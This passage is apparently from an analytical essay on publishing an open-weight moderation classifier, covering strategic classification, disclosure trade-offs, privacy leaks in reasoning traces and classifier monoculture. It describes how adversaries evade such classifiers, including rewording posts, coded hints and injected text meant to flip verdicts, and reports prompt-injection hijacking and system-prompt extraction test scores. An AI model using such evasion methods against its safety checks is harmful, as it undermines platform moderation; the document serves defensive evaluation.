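Publishing the classifier lets through 54 more advertisements than keeping it secret would, but a free classifier catches 837 more than having no classifier. The whole loss comes from the middle row. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, call this the "Goldilocks zone", where people are capable enough to use published knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves. They also warn against judging the risk by the most capable attackers alone. Trager's 95% figure comes from a research group, so it doesn't show that an ordinary cheat seller could do the same.

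### What evidence would decide between them

A useful test of Krueger's view would compare how often prohibited content gets past live services before and after the release. It would have to include comparable services that use private classifiers, because attackers may have improved everywhere. It would also need a random sample of posts, including ones the services allowed.

Trager's view depends on the size of the middle group. A platform could estimate this by recruiting testers with different levels of skill and giving half of them the weights. If the weights helped only the experts, and the experts mostly succeeded without them, Trager would be largely right. If the weights let many testers succeed who would otherwise have failed, Krueger's concern would be stronger.

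Mavroudis's prediction is the hardest to test because he gave no date for the long term. Someone could still measure whether outsiders report weaknesses, whether anyone fixes them, how long this takes, and how many platforms install the fix. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that disclosure often helps in computer security because a vendor can write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Repairing a weakness in a classifier's weights may require more training, and each platform then has to download the new version and retest it under its own policy.

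OpenAI doesn't appear to have released a successor to gpt-oss-safeguard, so any improvements probably haven't reached the official weights. Platforms can fix some problems themselves by revising the policy or adding another check, and outside researchers may have published improved versions.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than disclosure does in computer security. One of their examples is Grover, a system that writes and detects fake news. Its developers found that articles the detector let through were harder to detect afterwards, unless the detector was trained on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe count this as a reason against making a detector freely available.

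Their conclusion doesn't directly apply to gpt-oss-safeguard. They wrote in response to the release of text generators such as GPT-2, where defenders had to build something new before they could benefit. A classifier is a defensive tool that a small forum can use immediately. Their analysis also covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out other benefits of publication, such as making developers more accountable.

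Shevlane and Dafoe reject one common defence of publication, that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. If every developer reasoned this way, each release would look harmless even if the releases together did considerable harm. They suggest that researchers instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. By that test, OpenAI couldn't justify its release just because Llama Guard was already public.

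### Does a classifier have a key?

Researchers who favour openness often borrow the argument from computer security that a defence shouldn't rely on obscurity. Its classic form is Kerckhoffs's principle. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. This is a design requirement and doesn't oblige anyone to publish, but if a system meets it, publishing everything except the key does no harm.

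A cryptographic key is small enough to protect and easy to replace, and replacing it makes anything an adversary learned about the old key useless for future messages. Several parts of a moderation system have some of these properties.

| Possible key | Can the forum keep it secret? | Can the forum replace it cheaply? | What replacing it does to an adversary's earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No, once the developer publishes them | No | May undo some of it |
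| Policy wording | Yes | Yes | Very little, if the classifier follows the meaning |
| Threshold | Only for a time, because decisions reveal it | Yes | Affects only borderline posts |
| Private fine-tuning | Yes | No, it takes new training | Uncertain, because the new model still resembles the old one |
| Random choice of posts for human review | Yes | Yes, each choice is new | Prevents the seller from knowing which posts will escape review |

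Each operator gives gpt-oss-safeguard its own policy and could keep it secret. Hiding only the wording would protect little if the classifier is good, because a classifier that passes the tests for policy invariance gives nearly the same verdicts however the operator words the rules. Keeping the rules themselves secret would protect more, but the forum's players would then break rules they had no way of knowing, and a cheat seller could guess the most important rule anyway.

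Random review is the closest equivalent to a secret key, because a seller can't find out by private testing which posts will be reviewed. Suppose the forum sends a moderator a random 5% of the posts that the classifier allows. Even if a seller has a version that always passes the classifier, there is a 64% chance that a moderator will see at least one of their first 20 posts. However, this protection comes from the moderators and would work equally well with any classifier.

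A deeper problem with the cipher analogy is that every classifier makes mistakes even when nobody is attacking it, whereas a good cipher should be practically impossible to break without the key. Secrecy makes a classifier's mistakes harder to find but doesn't remove them, and no classifier tested so far is accurate enough to meet Kerckhoffs's requirement.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) argue in *Strategic Classification* that secrecy is "not a robust solution", because information about a classifier can leak and outsiders can often learn about it from its decisions. An operator that keeps its weights private should therefore still plan as if adversaries had them, and rely only on secrets it can readily replace.

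Swire's contrast between software and minefields is more useful here than the cipher comparison. As Shevlane and Dafoe summarise it, open code helps defenders because flaws are hard to hide and programmers can fix the ones that outsiders find. Outsiders can tell an army little about where it laid its mines, so it keeps the map secret. A classifier's weights are more like the code, and the forum's choice of posts to review is more like the map.

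### A published pass mark

Hardt and colleagues examined what happens when people know a classifier and adapt to it. They describe a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, f, which returns 1 for "accept" and −1 for "reject". Contestant sees it and may change an input x into y, at a cost c(x, y). Contestant chooses the y that gives the highest value of:

f(y) − c(x, y)

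Contestant gains 2 by being accepted instead of rejected, so it changes its input only if the change costs less than 2. Jury tries to give the correct label for the original input.

Suppose the forum's classifier scores posts from 0 to 100 for harm. Every harmful post scores 50 or more, and every harmless post scores less. The forum sets its cutoff at 50 and removes every post that reaches it. Lowering a score takes an author 0.2 units of effort per point, and authors will spend up to 2 units, so they are willing to lower a score by up to 10 points.

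| Original score | Kind of post | Mark at 50, nobody rewrites | Mark at 50, authors rewrite | Mark at 40, authors rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Harmless | Stays up | Stays up | Stays up |
| 45 | Harmless | Stays up | Stays up | Stays up, but only after rewriting |
| 55 | Harmful | Removed | Stays up | Removed |
| 65 | Harmful | Removed | Removed | Removed |

With the mark at 50, harmful posts that start between 50 and 60 get through. Moving the mark to 40 stops them, because no author will lower a post's score from 50 or above to below 40. Authors of harmless posts can still get their posts under the mark, so the final decisions are all correct again. In this model, the forum can publish its classifier without losing accuracy if it allows for the rewriting in advance.

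The harmless author at 45 pays for this. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the average cost to people who deserve to pass the "social burden":

social burden = average over deserving people of the lowest cost at which they could pass

If harmless posts are spread evenly between 0 and 50, a fifth of them start above the new mark and have to lose 5 points on average. The burden averages 1 point per harmless post, or 0.2 in units of cost. A mark of 45 would reduce the burden to a quarter of that, but it would let through harmful posts that start between 50 and 55. Milli and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of costs, any mark more accurate than the one an institution would choose if nobody adapted also increases the burden. They recommend considering marks between the two extremes.

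They also show that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and illustrate this with US credit-score data. On the forum, it might fall on players writing in a second language, who may find it harder to rephrase a post that the classifier has misjudged.

Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on 7,076 user tips from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. Their classifier beat a standard one even when spammers adapted only slightly and the researchers had considerably misjudged how hard it would be for spammers to adapt. The researchers simulated the adaptation, so the experiment doesn't show how real spammers would have behaved.

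### When secrecy raises error

The forum could secretly lower its mark to 40. If authors still believed the mark was 50, the author whose post scored 45 would leave it unchanged, and the forum would remove it. If 10% of all posts are harmless and score between 40 and 50, hiding the mark would raise the error rate from 0% to 10%.

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call this difference the price of opacity:

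price of opacity = error when people respond to their guess at the rule − error when they respond to the real rule

They also give a condition under which the price must be positive. Let A be the share of posts that the forum judges correctly only if it publishes the rule, and B the share that it judges correctly only if it keeps the rule secret. The price is A − B. Every post in B is a mistake under publication, so B can't exceed the error rate under publication, e. It follows that:

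A − B = (A + B) − 2B ≥ (A + B) − 2e

Secrecy therefore raises the error rate whenever A + B, the share of posts whose outcome depends on whether authors know the rule, is more than twice e. In the forum's example, A + B is 10% and e is 0%, so secrecy raises the error rate. If the classifier made mistakes on 8% of posts with a published rule, A + B would have to exceed 16%. Below that level, secrecy could either raise or lower the error rate.

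Ghalme and colleagues measured how much keeping a loan-approval rule secret increased its error rate. They used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site, and simulated applicants who learned the rule from other people's results. Secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few examples, and still by about 4 points when they had seen 4,096. With few examples, roughly half of the deserving applicants who would have passed under a published rule failed under the secret one. One simulated applicant would have received a loan if she had left her application alone, but she changed it because most of the people she knew had been refused.

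Keeping the rule secret can also work better than publishing it. The comparison uses the same classifier whether or not the rule is published, and that classifier already allows for people who know the rule. A forum that kept its threshold at 50 and revealed nothing might do better, as long as cheat sellers couldn't work out the threshold. A seller whose post scored 55, and who believed the threshold was 60, would see no need to rewrite the post, and the forum would remove it.

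Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, studied classifiers that change over time. People can't see the current version, so they respond to a weighted average of earlier ones. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly they forget. Secrecy can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. Under other conditions, the multiplier is the largest number of inputs that people can change into the same one. These are worst-case limits, and they assume that some fixed rule would classify everyone correctly.

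A compromise is to reveal several possible classifiers without saying which is in use. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) shows that finding the best set to reveal is NP-hard if people's prior beliefs can take any form, so there is probably no efficient general method.

### Where these models fail for text

All these results assume that people can change an input only so much. But someone can completely reword a post while leaving it just as harmful, and doing so may take almost no effort. If authors could lower a harmful post's score by 60 points instead of 10, the forum would have to move its mark from 50 to −10 and would remove every post.

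A cheat seller has a reason to study the classifier, but a player with a question about anti-cheat software probably won't study it. Suppose sellers can lower their scores by 30 points, ordinary players never rewrite anything, and the scores of harmless posts are spread evenly between 0 and 50. Removing posts that score above 20 would stop the sellers, but it would also remove 60% of harmless posts. Publishing the threshold would help only players who read it and acted on it.

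A single score also describes a policy-reading classifier poorly. gpt-oss-safeguard returns a verdict without a calibrated score, so the operator may have no threshold to adjust. Shao and colleagues' multiplier also loses its practical meaning, because people can turn an almost unlimited number of different posts into the same one.

For text, the most useful idea is Hardt and colleagues' distinction between changes that lose an adversary little and changes that lose it a lot. A spammer loses little by making a message longer or shorter, but without a link or phone number the message no longer brings in customers. A cheat seller likewise has to tell buyers what is for sale and how to get it. The forum's rule C1 concerns this information, so a classifier that applies the rule's meaning should be harder to avoid than one that reacts to the word "aimbot". Sellers may still avoid it by using hints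 that regular buyers understand but the classifier misses.

### OpenAI's resistance scores

Someone has to measure how well a particular classifier resists manipulation, because it can't be worked out from theory. OpenAI published several scores for gpt-oss-safeguard and the gpt-oss models it is based on, but it tested the models as chatbots. None of the scores measures how often an adversary can change a verdict.

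In the hijacking test, the system message tells the model not to say "access granted" unless a secret condition is met, and the user tries to make it say the phrase anyway. The phrase and password tests likewise use messages meant to trick the model into revealing something it should withhold. The extraction test checks whether a user can obtain the exact system message. Higher scores are better.

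| Test | gpt-oss-120b | safeguard-120b | gpt-oss-20b | safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-injection hijacking | 0.780 | 0.728 | 0.639 | 0.512 |
| Protecting a phrase, system message | 0.912 | 0.807 | 0.793 | 0.642 |
| Protecting a phrase, developer message | 0.909 | 0.789 | 0.661 | 0.439 |
| Protecting a password, system message | 0.965 | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.930 |
| Protecting a password, developer message | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.946 | 0.921 |
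| System prompt extraction | 0.832 | 0.993 | 0.881 | 0.867 |

The smaller safeguard model did worse than its base model on every test, and hijacking attempts succeeded against it almost half the time. The larger one was worse than its base model at resisting hijacking and protecting phrases, but better at protecting its system message and one kind of password. OpenAI acknowledges the safeguard models tend to do worse than their base models on these tests and calls for more research into why. It gives no sample sizes or confidence intervals, so the smallest differences may be noise.

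On a separate test with known jailbreaks, the larger safeguard model matched or slightly beat its base model in all four categories of harmful request, scoring between 0.982 and 0.993. The smaller model scored between 0.916 and 0.963, below its base model in every category. The training that improved the models' classification didn't consistently make them more resistant to jailbreaks, and the smaller model seems to have lost some resistance.

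OpenAI considers these scores less important than they would be for a chatbot, because it recommends the safeguard models only for internal use. That reasoning is weak for a platform that checks public posts, because an adversary's post goes directly to the classifier as a user message. The hijacking and phrase tests resemble this situation most closely, because they also set a user's text against instructions the model should follow. The extraction and password tests matter less if the classifier's output goes only to the platform's software, where whoever wrote the post can't read it.

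The forum would have to test its own policy to find out how much of this weakness carries over to classification. It could take 200 posts that violate the policy and run each twice, once unchanged and once with added text meant to influence the verdict. If the classifier flagged 180 of the originals and 120 of the altered posts, its recall would have fallen from 90% to 60%. The forum should make the same comparison on permitted posts, because a classifier that flagged everything with added text would look resistant if the forum tested only violating posts.

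## Deciding what to publish and to whom

OpenAI has released the classifier's weights, but the forum still has to decide how much to reveal about its own policy, settings, mistakes and decisions. Each disclosure would be useful to someone, and some would be much harder to take back than others.

| Part | Who needs it | What they can do with it | What it exposes | Can the publisher take it back? |
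|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Platforms, auditors, researchers | Run, test and retrain the classifier | A private copy for adversaries to test | No |
| Live policy | Users, auditors | Learn the rules and rerun disputed posts | Gaps and exceptions | No, but the operator can change the policy |
| Thresholds and routing | Auditors | Find posts that the classifier never received | Which posts get the least scrutiny | No, but the operator can change the settings |
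| Test set | Researchers, other developers | Recompute error rates and compare classifiers | Users' posts, and answers that later models may train on | No, but the operator can build a new one |
| Error rates | Anyone who relies on the service | Judge how far to trust it | The kinds of content it handles badly | No, but newer figures replace them |
| Single verdicts with reasons | The person affected, whoever hears the appeal | Contest the decision | The post and, over many cases, the policy | The operator can reverse a verdict but not recall copies |
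| Full reasoning traces | Developers, moderators, auditors | Find unclear rules and test whether the reasons explain the verdicts | Users' words, private rules and guesses about people | No |

People can keep copies of anything the forum publishes, so the decision to publish depends on whether the forum can later make an old version useless. A new policy makes the old one useless, but old weights keep working wherever someone has saved them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* acknowledges that after release, attackers could retrain the models for harmful purposes, and that OpenAI could not add protections or revoke access.

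The forum would face the same problem if it retrained the classifier on its moderators' past decisions and released the new weights. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (Ahrend, Eder et al., 2026) cites studies in which language models reproduced personal details from their training data. The released weights could therefore permanently expose private posts.

Verdicts can reveal more together than separately. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) describes a way to extract hidden moderation criteria from Reddit communities. A forum that keeps its policy secret but publishes thousands of posts with their verdicts may still reveal much of it.

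### Full, vetted, delayed or summarised

Full publication suits material that many people can use and that contains nothing private, such as the rules and the error rates. Vetted access is better for records that someone should check but the public shouldn't see. OpenAI combined the two for its child-safety image classifier, which vetted organisations can use while everyone can read the model card. An operator that does its own vetting can turn away its critics. An independent body could choose the researchers instead, or the operator could at least publish its criteria and the number of applicants it refused.

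Delaying publication works when the information becomes less sensitive over time. Once the forum has a new test set, it can publish the old one without spoiling its next evaluation. Delay does very little for privacy, since a player's illness is still private a year later. It also means some readers get information too late, such as a player who wants to appeal a ban today but can't read the policy until next year.

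Summaries are the easiest to publish, but readers can't check them. They can also identify people when the counts are small. If the forum reports one removal for threats in a section with 12 members, the other members may well know whose post it was. A good arrangement is to publish the summary and let a vetted auditor recompute it from the records.

When in doubt, the forum should start with narrow access, because it can widen access later but can't narrow it. It should also set a date for reviewing each restriction, or temporary secrecy will probably become permanent.

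### What traces reveal about people

Suppose a player posts: "Marta from my school uses an aimbot. I've been stuck at home since the chemo started and she still beats me." The classifier allows the post under A2, which covers reports of suspected cheaters. It produces this trace: "The user accuses a classmate, Marta, of cheating. The user appears to be a minor with cancer. A2 applies."

This invented trace repeats the name of someone who didn't write the post. It also turns two hints into a statement about the author's age and health. A tool that removed only text copied from the post would miss that statement.

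*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) reports similar inferences by AI agents that combine information from several tools. Switching on reasoning in four models reduced leaks in their final responses from 89.4% to 81.4%, but some reasoning traces contained a sensitive conclusion that the final response left out. Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *Leaky Thoughts*, found that more reasoning made personal assistants' final answers more cautious, while their traces leaked more. Higher reasoning effort could therefore put more personal information in the forum's logs, even if the notices to players appear to contain none.

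To test direct copying, Ahrend and colleagues gave six language models made-up personal details of 11 kinds, told them not to repeat the details, and then asked for them. The models leaked the details in 52.3% of cases when they answered directly and 86.3% when they reasoned step by step. These rates don't predict how often a classifier would repeat personal details, because the researchers were deliberately trying to extract them. With reasoning, the models revealed the details that the researchers rated least risky, such as names and employers, 98.3% of the time, compared with 55.0% for credit card and social security numbers. This pattern is still useful, because a name may be the most sensitive detail in a forum post.

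Redaction helps, but when Ahrend and colleagues compared several automatic detectors, none worked best across all models. The simplest looks for patterns such as the "@" in an email address, which wouldn't catch Marta's name. If the forum published 500 traces a month with two personal details in each, even a detector that caught 95% of those details would leave 50 exposed each month.

A developer could instead train the model to keep private details out of its reasoning. *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (2026) proposes teaching models to follow instructions while they reason, using examples unrelated to privacy, such as reasoning in the voice of Albert Einstein. But OpenAI avoided directly optimising gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning traces, and training a classifier to omit private details from its traces could make them a worse record of how it reached its verdict.

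### The guidance on raw traces

OpenAI's download page for the model describes raw traces as "meant for developers and safety practitioners", not for general users. The model's page on Microsoft's AI platform, Foundry (*gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*), repeats this. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that a trace may contain harmful content or reveal instructions that the operator wanted to keep private. It recommends having a second model write a summary for users and block anything harmful.

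If the forum publishes its policy, the second reason largely disappears, but the first reason and the privacy problem remain. If the forum removes a post because it contains someone's home address, showing the trace to other people could spread the address again. A summary would reduce these risks, but it can't make a misleading trace accurate.

A forum could also reveal traces by accident. OpenAI asks companies hosting gpt-oss models to return the raw trace through one common interface unless the request excludes it. A developer who forwards the whole response to a player's browser would send the trace too.

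### Does one company's classifier become everyone's standard?

When OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told VentureBeat that safety has no single definition and that any standard reflects the values of the organisation that creates it. He argued that if the whole industry adopted OpenAI's standards, one view of safety could become entrenched and cut short wider work on what different parts of society need.

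The obvious reply, made in ROOST's announcement of the model, is that organisations supply their own policies, so they don't have to adopt OpenAI's rules. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) notes that few decision-makers can afford to build their own automated systems. Without a classifier that accepts custom policies, a small forum would probably use one with another company's rules built in.

Training can affect how a model applies a forum's rules, even when the forum writes them. If gpt-oss-safeguard learned from human experts' judgments, as Safety Reasoner did, it may apply their sense of a word that the forum's policy leaves undefined, such as "graphic". Neumann and colleagues raise a related concern, that a model may give a developer's hidden instructions in the prompt priority over a community's rules. A forum that runs its own copy can see the whole prompt, but it can't remove the effects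 of training by editing the policy.

In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested how far a written policy can override a model's training. They ran 13 models, including gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, under a conventional safety policy and two variants. One variant allowed any mention of self-harm and banned any mention of sexual content. The other banned even neutral information about five sensitive topics. On 779 prompts in four languages, the variants should have changed more than 15% of verdicts, but the models changed only about 5% on average. The models were about as accurate with no policy as with the conventional one, which also suggests that they relied on their training.

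Weng and colleagues' switch from a strict to a lenient policy changed many more verdicts than Alloula and colleagues' policy variants did. The lenient policy relaxed the rules in general, whereas the variants contradicted common rules about particular topics. Models seem to adapt readily to a policy that is stricter or more lenient overall, but not to one that reverses a familiar judgment.

The type of forum therefore matters. In another test, most models correctly applied a policy that banned only ball sports, although Llama Guard and Nemotron, two of the three dedicated safety classifiers, did poorly. A rule about aimbots is probably closer to the ball-sports rule than to the self-harm variants, so ROOST's reply should hold fairly well for the gaming forum. The reply is weaker for a support group that lets members describe their own self-harm. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) raises a further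 difficulty, that members of the same community can interpret reclaimed slurs differently. No single reading would suit all of them, whether it came from OpenAI or the group's own moderators.

These results are inconclusive for gpt-oss-safeguard. The 5% is an average over all 13 models, and the researchers capped each output at 512 tokens. OpenAI advises against a cap so that the model has room to reason. Anyone can repeat the test on the released weights with a higher limit.

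A shared classifier can also repeat the same mistake wherever it is used. Suppose five forums each wrongly remove 1 in 20 permitted posts. The chance that all five remove a given permitted post is 1 in 3.2 million if their mistakes are independent, but 1 in 20 if they all make the same mistakes. Bommasani, Creel and Kumar (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, found that systems trained on the same data were more likely to fail the same people. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even if it is more accurate for each user alone. Their model concerns employers and lenders screening applicants, so the proof may not carry over to forums.

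Platforms can reduce their dependence on one company in several ways:

- Use neutral labels. When Alloula and colleagues removed all mention of safety and asked for class 1 or class 2, the models made more than twice as many changes under the variants. OpenAI's policy template has the heading "SAFE" above permitted content, which a forum with unusual rules could replace.
- Correct the classifier's verdicts. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) uses classifiers' internal states to estimate when a verdict is wrong under the operator's policy. This improved adherence for three classifiers on two datasets, though gpt-oss-safeguard was not one of them.
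- Use a different classifier. Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, present one from the University of Maryland and the bank Capital One that also takes custom policies. The September *AdaGuard* paper describes training on policies of 1 to 100 rules, including examples that show how a changed policy changes the verdict. Its 4-billion-parameter model scored 89.3% on the team's own benchmark but 71.8% on DynaBench, so policies written by others may still be harder for it.

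Changing developers doesn't guarantee independent mistakes, because two classifiers may descend from the same family of models, as PolyGuard and YuFeng-XGuard do.

### What the forum decides

Suppose the gaming forum receives 100,000 posts a month and has a handful of volunteer moderators. It runs an unmodified copy of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b under version 2 of its policy, behind a fast filter.

**Players.** When the forum removes a post, the player who wrote it receives this notice: "We removed your post under rule C1, which bans requests for sellers of cheats. The relevant words are 'Who sells an aimbot'. A classifier flagged the post, and no moderator has reviewed it. You can appeal to a moderator." To produce this notice, the forum has the classifier output the relevant words in an added field, and its software checks that they appear in the post. In the EU, the forum would also have to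 check that the notice meets its legal duty to state reasons.

The notice gives the player something to contest and makes no claim about how the model reached its verdict. The forum withholds the trace because the trace may contain information about other people, and because nobody has tested whether it explains the verdict. The forum would reconsider if tests showed that traces usually drive verdicts, and if many successful appeals depended on a misreading that the notice had left out. Moderators could then add a short extract from the trace to the notice after checking it for private details.

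The auditor receives the exact policy, the settings, the filter and its threshold, a random sample of full decision records, and a random sample of all posts. The forum can't redact the decision records first, because the auditor needs the original text to replay a decision, and removing Marta's name would change that text. Instead, the forum protects the records with small samples, a confidentiality agreement and a deletion date. If the auditor couldn't store the records securely, they would work on the forum's machines. If a later audit covered only error rates, the forum would leave out the traces.

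**The public.** The forum publishes the full policy with its examples, a log of changes, the model version and settings, the error rates with sample sizes, and a Judge Card. Players need to know the rules, and the exact text lets anyone with suitable hardware rerun the classifier on a disputed post. Neumann and colleagues note that some moderators may want to keep such instructions private because they fear that publishing them makes circumvention easier, so the forum looks for evidence of this.

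Each month, moderators check 1,000 random posts that the system allowed. If they found 2 cheat advertisements before the forum published its rules and examples and 4 afterwards, the difference could easily be due to chance. A rise from 2 to 12 probably wouldn't be, though sellers may have become more active for other reasons. If the new advertisements also imitated the published examples, the forum would give the examples only to the auditor and keep the rules public.

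The forum keeps the filter's threshold private because publishing it would show sellers how to avoid the slower classifier, and players don't need it to understand a removal. If the auditor found that the filter was keeping many violations from reaching the slower classifier, the forum would publish the share of violations the filter misses and lower the threshold or replace the filter.

The forum keeps the test set private until it has a new one, and then publishes the posts whose authors agree. If too few agreed for the published posts to be representative, it would offer the full set to vetted researchers instead.
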